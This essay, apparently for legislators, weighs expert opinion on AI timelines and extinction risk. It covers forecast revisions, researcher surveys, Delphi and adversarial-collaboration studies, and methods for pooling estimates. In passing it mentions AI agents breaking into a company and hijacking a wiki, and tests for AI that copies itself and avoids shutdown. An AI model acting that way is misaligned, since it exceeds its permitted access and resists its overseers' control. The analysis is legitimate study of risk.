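Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project is now the common reference point for timelines. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one participant described some of their own dates as closer to "Eli's" (the forecaster Eli Lifland's) and others as closer to "Daniel's". After checking their numbers, they decided that this wasn't quite accurate and that their own views weren't very stable. Scott Alexander, whose blog has a large following, has also helped to spread the project's work. In *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*, he said he expected to move most of his writing on AI to the project's blog for a while.

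The project publishes its revisions, so anyone can see what moved its forecasts in 2026:

- In February Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised this to about 75%.
- By April Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
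- In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines slightly. They said their earlier method, which relied on METR's measurements of task length, had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what length of task would amount to full automation. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and felt somewhat more confident.
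- On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI.

They gave several reasons for the November change, but the largest was a single METR report. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the boldest in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

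They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The project's own model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

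The rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the methods share data. Two of them rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the staff reports may be too optimistic. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, the same calculation would give an AI speed-up of only about 1.2, and the last estimate in the table would presumably be much later.

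Other people changed their minds in response to the same report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Because they were all reacting to one report, their changes of mind count as little more than one piece of evidence, except to the extent that they checked METR's work or knew something METR didn't.

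Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, approved of the direction but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also asked why anyone had needed three people from METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. A reasonable answer is that METR's estimate is better evidence than the companies' claims, because the companies gain from sounding powerful and METR doesn't sell AI models.

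In the November revision, the forecasters seem to have relied more on evidence than on their reputation to persuade readers. They said what had surprised them, showed their calculations and admitted that their model had been wrong. People who simply copy their dates are relying on reputation instead. In September, Kokotajlo gave senators a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. Six weeks later he thought it likely by the end of 2027, so a senator who had adopted the earlier figure was out of date.

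### Institutions and money

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction have merged into a single community, which sustains itself through recruitment and research that reinforce each other. They examined its web forums and career advice, its forecasting, its safety research and its prize competitions. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and carry the community's ideas with them.

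A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from one charity and a grant from another, and then publish a forecast that the next student reads. People who find the arguments weak mostly leave or never join, so those who remain agree more than a random group of equally informed people would. No one has to be dishonest or careless for this to happen. It helps to explain how a legislator could hear the same opinion at a think tank, a company and a university and mistake it for three independent opinions.

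None of this shows that the community is wrong. Cancer researchers also share journals, conferences and funders, which is no reason to doubt that cancer is harmful. Knowing how people came to agree can help a legislator judge how many independent opinions there are, but not whether those opinions are true. Funders can also pay for disagreement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, although its staff had a large part in deciding what counted as a good objection.

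### Saying whom you defer to

As a remedy, Clarke suggests that people who give a date for powerful AI should say how they arrived at it and name anyone they are deferring to. People who ask for a date should ask for the same information. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar proposal, and adds that people needn't stop deferring. If they say "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X", critics can argue with Yudkowsky's reasons or check whether he really thinks X, instead of arguing with a vague consensus.

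Many in the community also try to keep both an independent impression, based on their own reading of the arguments, and an all-things-considered view, which takes other people's opinions into account as well. The all-things-considered view is usually the better guide to action, but anyone combining several people's opinions needs their independent impressions.

Suppose, for example, that two researchers have separate evidence of a danger, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Together, their evidence should raise a legislator's credence in the danger from 5% to about 17%. But if the second researcher has already heard from the first and reports a view based on both sets of evidence, that report has a combined ratio of 4. A legislator who treats the two reports as independent will count the first researcher's evidence twice and arrive at about 30%.

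It is hard to keep the two estimates apart. One commenter on Clarke's post warned that when an admired person gives technical reasons why AI is a few years away, listeners may think the reasons convinced them when they are really deferring to the speaker. They have also heard only the reasons the speaker chose to pass on. Clarke replied to another commenter that adopting an argument because you find it persuasive isn't deference. A fair test might be whether you can answer an objection the speaker never mentioned.

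Nobody can work out everything alone. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* includes its writer's admission of having stopped thinking independently for a while because the subject was frightening and difficult, but it also says that nobody is going to derive a timeline from first principles. A more realistic aim is to check the one or two assumptions that matter most and say openly where the rest came from.

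Automatically rejecting someone's views is no better than deferring to them. Another commenter worried that if Gary Marcus said today's methods could never produce human-level AI, people in the community might expect it even sooner, just because they don't respect him.

Congress could borrow these habits by asking each expert witness for an independent impression, an all-things-considered view, and the names of the people who most influenced the difference between the two. One of Clarke's model answers is "I don’t have independent views and I honestly don’t know who to defer to". Few witnesses would say that on camera to a Senate committee, so staff should ask in writing before the hearing.

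## Setting one person's view beside the rest of the field

Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe and LeCun does not, but a legislator can learn very little from this about what AI researchers in general believe, because three people are too few and these three are famous for their work on neural networks. A slightly larger group is not much more informative. Three of the five experts who contributed to *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) answered no. Even if 70% of all experts would answer yes, a random sample of five would have a majority of noes about one time in six.

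### Two surveys, two headlines

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was higher, at 16.2% according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave much higher estimates. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

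A larger survey seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were far more common answers, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

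The 5% and 3% results are compatible, though a campaigner could quote the first and an industry lobbyist the second. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may think misinformation is certain, and so name misinformation as their main worry. A further 4% of answers were about keeping AI under control and 1% were about people losing power to it, so up to about 8% named something close to what Hinton fears.

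O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because it treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how unsure they are. Katja Grace, who leads the other survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that policymakers already rely on guesses about the future. She adds that people used to say nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the survey answers disprove that. She doesn't consider the figures reliable forecasts, which seems right. A legislator can use them as evidence that concern is widespread, but not that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

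### What the wording did, and who replied

Grace and colleagues put different versions of their questions to different people, chosen at random, and some of the differences were large:

- The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.
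- People who had to name the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. For people who instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the same point was 34 years away.
- The median chance of AI causing extinction or a similar disaster was 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, although this is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster.

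A legislator should therefore be wary of comparing Hinton's date or probability with a survey's unless both answer the same question.

Most of the researchers invited to each survey didn't reply. AI Impacts, which runs the survey by Grace's team, reports answers from 15% of 18,459 working email addresses. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started their questionnaire, but the answers they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited.

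A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored Grace's invitation, suspects that junior people and people keen to be heard are more likely to answer. Grace has some good evidence against a serious bias. Her invitation didn't mention risk, she paid respondents, and senior and junior respondents gave similar probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else, so campaigners can't have produced that figure.

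Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of such machines. The median is a fair picture of what AI researchers would say if asked, but many of them would be answering a question they had barely considered.

Self-selection can have a much larger effect than it seems to have had here. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question about extinction, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are not typical, though some of the gap may reflect two years of progress in AI.

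### Do the calm experts know the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and thought people could simply switch off an AI that behaved badly. The other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

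The least worried people were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea behind Hinton's carbon dioxide story, that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals.

People who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety, and people who find the first article silly tend to stop reading, so the survey doesn't show that sceptics are calm because they haven't done the reading. Some respondents may also have known the idea without its technical name. Field's most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance. Only about ten of the 111 were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme to which Field belonged. With a 10% response rate,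 the survey is better evidence that the two clusters exist than of how many people belong to each.

### Asking the same experts three times

A survey records what people think before they have heard one another's reasons. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times, and between rounds they see everyone's anonymized answers and reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

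If companies and governments took no new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They rated dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%, and put misaligned AI at about 17%. They thought pragmatic, cost-effective measures would cut the figure for misaligned AI to 9%.

These figures are much less alarming than a comparison with Hinton's suggests, because a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. They may also be too high. Even with the pragmatic measures, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, there would be a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks this way because they are probably correlated. They also admit that their experts specialize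 in AI risk and have no proven forecasting skill. Some had nominated themselves, and only 20% of the invited experts the team could track took part.

Anonymity helps prevent deference. Participants in a Delphi study don't know who made each argument, so Hinton's prizes can't lead them to give his argument more weight than the same argument from a graduate student.

After three rounds, the experts still disagreed most sharply about the question that matters most here, which is how likely a catastrophe is. The disagreement was particularly sharp for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. An average hides this disagreement. Ten experts who all say 20% have the same average as eight who say 1% and two who say 96%, but no one in the second group believes anything close to 20%.

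### Eight weeks of argument

Experts might agree if they had longer to argue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to test this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who strongly disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were specialists, whom the organisers found through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Both groups read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

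At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had moved them. A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach 20%.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both gave a chance of around 90% that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the concerned expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

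The participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Still, the sceptics said that demonstrations would move them more than theory. AI agents have since broken into a real company, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

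This lack of movement also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and the rest said it was complicated. The organisers of the AI project also chose participants for their strong disagreement, so researchers who have barely considered the subject might move much more.

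### What LeCun and the pessimists disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast to find out why people disagree about AI. The study used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort them into facts, forecasts, definitions, causes and values. Two people checked the results for 30 of the speakers. Optimists and pessimists about extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Values mattered much more in the argument over whether AI companions are good for people.

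LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun argues that developers will build AI gradually and find countermeasures as problems appear. For example, he expects each person's own AI assistant to block attempts to manipulate them with AI, like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread so fast that nobody keeps a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, and that people would get no second chance.

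Hinton is far less certain than Yampolskiy, but he too disagrees with LeCun about how soon AI will surpass people and whether anyone will be able to control it. If LeCun is right that people will be able to correct each failure before a worse one happens, it matters much less that Hinton doesn't know of a perfect way to control AI.

Real incidents can test this. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports LeCun, because people recovered from it and are now working on defences. But his argument also depends on people noticing failures in time, and agents had been hijacking a German wiki for two months. A committee could track how long companies take to detect each incident and whether that time is falling. It would learn more from this than from another debate between the two men. Since they disagree mostly about facts and not values, the results ought to matter to both.

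### Panels and the people who chair them

Governments often deal with a divided field by appointing a panel. The best-known AI panel produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in 2023. Bengio led the 96 experts who worked on the first full edition. They included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

A panel like this can limit one person's influence, because dozens of colleagues can object to claims the evidence doesn't support. But its chair, Bengio, is one of the most prominent people in the debate. A chair can affect which questions the panel takes up and which sentences it puts first, even if the other members check every fact. A legislator who has heard Bengio's warnings shouldn't count the report as a wholly separate opinion. Its most informative findings would be any that go against what he was already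 saying.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that the report's main purpose is to bring evidence together, not to create agreement where there is none. He thinks no established process creates that agreement for AI policy, and he wants NeurIPS, the field's leading conference (more than 16,000 people attended in 2024), to do it. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors reach agreement by discussion rather than by vote.

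Bommasani accepts that the AI industry has a large presence at NeurIPS and would manage this with rules on conflicts of interest. His proposal seems promising for narrow technical questions, such as whether current models can tell when someone is testing them. It would probably help less with questions that are partly political, such as whether Congress has a year to act.

Any panel that writes by agreement may also hide the views of its most and least worried members. Suppose nine members put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. All ten could sign a sentence calling the risk "uncertain but potentially serious", and readers wouldn't learn that one member thought catastrophe more likely than not. The climate panel reduces this problem by tying its terms for likelihood to numerical ranges, describing competing interpretations and attaching dissenting comments. An AI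 panel could go further by collecting every member's estimate privately before the first meeting and publishing the whole range.

Standing panels of forecasters publish numerical forecasts. One of them, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The superforecasters, who in the 2022 tournament had expected slower progress than the experts did, now said 2028. Before the survey closed, METR published a result for a new Anthropic model that put some of the answers out of date.

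Numerical forecasts can also be misread. LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI's progress most resembled a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The organisers corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert might answer 23% because they think rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, or because they are sure of an ambiguous outcome that 23% of the panel would call rapid.

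### Who is out of step?

The field's apparent opinion depends heavily on which part of it someone asks:

| Group | Median estimate of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Sceptics after eight weeks of argument, 2023 | 0.12% by 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% by 2100 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
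| Concerned participants after eight weeks of argument, 2023 | 20% by 2100 |
| AI safety leaders at a summit, 2026 | 25% by 2100 |
| Audience at the Harvard event | About 50% |

Differences in definition can't account for a range of more than 400 to 1, although the tournament's figures are for extinction alone and most of the others also include a permanent loss of human power.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts LeCun's estimate at 0%, Hinton's at about 50% and Yudkowsky's at almost 100%. Sources differ on Hinton's estimate. Snoswell and colleagues' introduction gives it as 10–20% within three decades, while Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that Hinton's independent personal assessment is above 50%. Both may be right if the higher figure is Hinton's independent impression and the lower one takes account of colleagues who are less worried.

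Hinton's estimate of 10–20% does not make him an outlier among AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, 41% to 51% of those in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. His estimate of 50% is well above most of theirs. LeCun is an outlier too: if his estimate of zero means one chance in a thousand, his odds of catastrophe are about 53 times lower than the median researcher's, while Hinton's at 50% are 19 times higher. But compared with the superforecasters, LeCun looks ordinary and Hinton looks extreme. A legislator who hears that someone is "out of step with the experts" should ask which experts and which claim the speaker means.

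### The case for going with the average

Suppose two friends work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally good at this in the past, neither should simply insist on their own answer. The philosopher David Christensen uses this example to support what philosophers call the equal weight view. Gregory Lewis's 2017 essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* extends the idea to whole fields. Applied to AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

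1. When equally reliable people with the same evidence disagree, none of them has a reason to assume that the others made the mistake.
2. Each should therefore give the others' opinions as much weight as their own, or more if the others are more reliable.
3. An outsider has even less reason to favour one of them. Finding Hinton convincing adds only the opinion of someone less reliable than the experts.
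4. No individual is so much more reliable than everyone else that their opinion should outweigh the rest of the field.
5. An outsider should therefore adopt an average of expert opinion, weighted by reliability.

Lewis's approach still lets people think for themselves. An expert can keep arguing for an unusual independent impression while acting on the field's average view, and the field needs experts who do this.

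A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records after weeks of study probably isn't strong enough to be an exception.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann that seems to support modesty. It says that rational people can't keep disagreeing if they start with the same probabilities and all know one another's current ones. But the assumption that they start with the same probabilities is doubtful. As the adversarial collaboration shows, people who start out expecting slow change and those who start by thinking of extinct animals can both reason well and still disagree widely.

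The fourth step is the weakest. It is plausible if researchers' mistakes are independent, but much less plausible if they tend to make the same ones. Suppose 1,000 researchers expect some milestone in 2040 on average, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Their average is then about as informative as two independent opinions. A forecaster who is as accurate as each of them, whose errors are unrelated to theirs, and who says 2028 should get a third of the weight, which would move the combined estimate to 2036. If the researchers' errors were independent, this forecaster would hardly change the estimate.

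Errors shared by many researchers have been a problem in forecasting the pace of AI. For example, Eric Schmidt was right about AI's progress in mathematics, while the median researcher's forecast was off by decades.

### The case for sometimes backing the outlier

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) attacks modesty as a general rule. He thinks people should judge how far to trust a field by asking whether its members have good reasons to find and correct their mistakes. His argument has four main steps:

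1. Collective opinion is reliable when people gain by being right and anyone who spots an error can profit from correcting it, as in the market for a heavily traded share.
2. Elsewhere this can fail. The people who decide may not benefit from deciding well, those who know better may be unable to prove it, or everyone may be stuck in a bad arrangement that nobody can leave alone.
3. Outsiders can sometimes see that one of these problems exists.
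4. In such cases the majority's opinion is weaker evidence, and someone with a good argument against it may well be right.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is the Bank of Japan. He agreed with economists who said it was creating too little money, and felt vindicated when the bank changed its policy and the economy improved. The bank's governors had little to gain personally from getting the policy right. Yudkowsky was choosing between experts, as a legislator has to, rather than inventing a new theory of money.

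AI research has some of these problems. Researchers earn money and reputation by making systems more capable, not by accurately estimating the chance of extinction. So their median estimate of 5% may deserve less trust than aeronautical engineers' opinion of a wing. But bad incentives don't show whether that estimate is too low or too high. They might make company researchers too calm and safety researchers too frightened. Cranks also have explanations for why the establishment is wrong, and Yudkowsky is himself an outlier, so the principle he defends favors his own views.

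In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the disagreement is itself a bad sign. They think nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe. Experts in a mature field don't split like this over how a machine works, they argue, so AI must be at an early stage, rather like alchemy. They find this immaturity less reassuring than usual because AI companies can grow powerful systems without understanding them, whereas physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter couldn't build a bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to examine both sides' arguments and decide for themselves.

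They are right that disagreement is no reason to relax. If engineers were split over whether a bridge would collapse, sensible people wouldn't drive across it. But disagreement shows only that the answer is uncertain. Experts also disagree about whether there is intelligent life on other planets, and nobody is in danger as a result. If the field really is like alchemy, that counts against anyone who is nearly certain, including Yudkowsky. Their advice to examine the arguments is good for specialists and for anyone with months to spare, but it returns most legislators to the original problem that they can't tell whether the premises are true.

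### When an outlier deserves extra weight

Both sides can be partly right. The average is a sensible place to start, and a legislator should move further towards an outlier when more of these conditions hold:

- The outlier has evidence that most of the field lacks, and somebody independent can check it.
- Most of the field hasn't studied the outlier's argument, and people who do study it tend to move towards it, including some who would rather not.
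- The outlier has been right against the majority before, on the same kind of question.
- The majority has a reason to get this question wrong that doesn't apply equally to the outlier.
- The outlier will name something that should happen soon if they are right and probably won't if they are wrong.

By these tests, Hinton deserves extra weight on what neural networks can learn, but not on "maybe a year".

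Like Hinton, LeCun had early success with neural networks, so he also deserves a hearing when he says that language models have limits. That success gives little support to a risk estimate of zero, which also requires every future design to be safe. Yudkowsky meets the second condition only in part. Field's survey suggests that many researchers don't know the arguments he helped to develop, but nine superforecasters and two specialists spent a median of 80 hours on the case for concern and hardly changed their minds. His work is a good reason to ask researchers who haven't considered the danger to do so, but it doesn't justify replacing their 5% with his near-certainty until more of them change their minds or his predictions start to come true where theirs fail.

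## From one person's opinion to a policy decision

Suppose a committee has asked a prominent thinker about their expertise, interests and past forecasts, and has decided that their view of AI deserves some weight. The committee still has to combine that view with everything else it knows and choose a policy. Some philosophers think an expert's opinion should replace a layperson's own reasons, and others think the layperson should add it to those reasons.

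### Replacement or advice

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) argues that when an authority believes something, that fact replaces my other reasons for or against believing it. She calls this pre-emption and bases it on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light even when late, without weighing the lateness against the law. On her account, I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working out the question myself.

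Her book *Epistemic Authority* adds that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person deferring would have had reason to believe the opposite too. This is a good test of deference. A senator who follows Hinton now, but would have ignored him if he had called AI safe, is not deferring to him.

Raz's argument for replacing one's own judgment with an expert's rests on track records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee would answer 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an expert would answer 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 44 questions, and the expert would be right on 32 of those. If the committee followed its own answer on a randomly chosen quarter of the disagreements and the expert's on the rest, it would get 75 questions right on average, compared with 80 if it always followed the expert. Party loyalty and donors' interests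 can also influence an official's own thinking, so relying on it less may reduce bias.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, finds this argument intuitive but mistaken. People can follow an expert every time without setting their own reasons aside, if they find that the expert's word outweighs those reasons. Always following the expert is also not the best policy. If the committee overrules the expert on only five questions, where it has very strong evidence, and is right on four of them, its score rises from 80 to 83.

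She also points out that replacement gives no guidance when authorities disagree. A senator who let Hinton's opinion replace all other reasons, and then did the same with LeCun's, would have no reasons left for choosing between them. And people who lose faith in an authority have no other evidence to rely on, because they have had no reason to collect any. Zagzebski accepts that degrees of authority matter when authorities compete, but says that people commit themselves fully to some authorities instead of dividing their trust by percentages.

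The two also disagree about absurd claims. *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of experts who predict that it will rain millstones tomorrow. Zagzebski says a claim like that can make someone stop being an authority for me. Lackey replies that it seems absurd only because I am comparing it with my other evidence, which replacement forbids. A 99% chance of extinction sounds similarly absurd to many legislators. But their disbelief is much weaker evidence about AI than about the weather, because people have long experience of weather and none of machines smarter than they are.

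Lackey would treat every expert as an adviser, like the expert witnesses whom jurors weigh against each other. An adviser has to be able to explain a claim and answer challenges to it. She describes a cancer specialist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer. The specialist hasn't seen the test results and is relying only on a colleague's word, so although the diagnosis is correct, she can't answer the patient's questions. Hinton is in a similar position when he passes on other researchers' forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive.

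Her model also has a weakness. As she says, a layperson who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains things clearly and listens well, but a charming expert can do both and still be wrong.

Whether a committee should defer entirely to experts can depend on the claim. If every evaluator who has tested a model agrees that it can break into a well-defended network, a senator gains nothing by weighing their judgment against a hunch. On extinction, nobody is so clearly reliable that their opinion should replace everything else. Even a senator who deferred completely to Hinton would remain uncertain, because Hinton says that experts are guessing.

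### Correcting and averaging the estimates

A committee with several advisers needs a way to combine their estimates. In an invented example, a thinker puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, as Roman Yampolskiy does, and the committee's other trusted experts put it at 5%. The thinker's past forecasts have been overconfident, so the committee corrects the 99% before using it.

The correction halves the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A 99% chance is odds of 99 to 1. The square root of 99 is about 9.95, and odds of 9.95 to 1 are a 91% chance. The correction never moves an estimate from above 50% to below it, so it may be too weak for someone who was wrong about the whole picture and not just overconfident.

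The committee then gives the thinker a tenth of the weight and the others nine-tenths. It can average the probabilities:

0.1 × 91% + 0.9 × 5% = 13.6%.

Or it can average the log-odds, which are 2.30 for the thinker and −2.94 for the others:

0.1 × 2.30 + 0.9 × (−2.94) = −2.42, which converts back to 8.2%.

The results differ because the plain average adds probabilities, while averaging log-odds multiplies odds. In the plain average, the thinker's estimate contributes 9.1 percentage points however low the other estimates are. The thinker's odds are about 189 times the others', and averaging the log-odds multiplies the others' odds by the tenth root of 189, which is only 1.7.

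*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and has no idea which to trust, should say 5.5%, the plain average, rather than the 3.2% that comes from averaging log-odds. This makes sense if one of the experts is right and the listener doesn't know which. Suppose one inspector says a lift has a 50% chance of falling today and another says one in a trillion. Averaging their log-odds gives about one in a million, but most people would think the lift too dangerous to use.

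The case for averaging experts' log-odds is that log-odds measure evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains that an expert's log-odds are the log-odds they started with plus the strength of each piece of evidence they have seen. Averaging log-odds therefore averages the experts' evidence. It also takes proper account of strong evidence that a risk is tiny, whereas a plain average of probabilities hardly changes if one expert's estimate is one in a million rather than one in a thousand.

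Each rule also fails a consistency test that the other passes, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). One test is whether the combined probabilities for separate causes add up to the combined probability for the total. Suppose one expert gives a 40% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI and 10% from misuse, a second gives 10% and 40%, and the two can't both happen. Both experts put the total at 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 25% for each cause, which matches that total, but averaging the log-odds gives about 21% for each, or only 43% altogether.

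The other test is whether the committee gets the same result if it averages the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose everyone accepts that a new incident has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the committee updates its plain average of 13.6%, it gets 32%. If the experts update first and the committee then averages their new estimates with the same weights, it gets 22%. Averaging log-odds gives 21% in either order. Someone who prefers the plain average could answer that the incident fits the thinker's view better than the others', so the thinker's weight should rise too, and that raising it brings the 22% up to 32%.

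No formula can pass both tests. Some statisticians don't mind, because a combined estimate isn't one person's belief and needn't behave like one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) is about matching the rule to the situation and the stakes, which seems the sensible approach. I expect the plain average to work better when experts hold rival pictures of how AI will develop and only one can be right.

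 Averaging log-odds suits experts who share a picture but have seen different evidence.

Both rules need care with extreme views. With a plain average, the committee should give a thinker a tenth of the weight only if it believes the thinker's picture has a one in ten chance of being right. If it believes the chance is one in 50, the weight should be a fiftieth, which lowers the average from 13.6% to 6.7%. With log-odds, a single estimate of exactly 0% makes the average zero. Field describes LeCun's estimate as effectively zero, so a committee using this rule would have to ask him for an exact figure.

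A committee might also correct a group's estimate in the other direction. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* finds that averages of many people's probabilities are more accurate when moved towards 0% or 100%. One reason is that estimates near either end of the scale have more room to err towards the middle, so random errors tend to pull the average towards 50%. This doesn't conflict with halving the thinker's log-odds, because one overconfident person's estimate can be too extreme while a crowd's average is not extreme enough.

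### Weighting experts by test questions

The thinker's tenth of the weight was a guess. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a way to set such weights by testing the experts, which Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe. It works in four steps:

1. Analysts write about ten test questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will.
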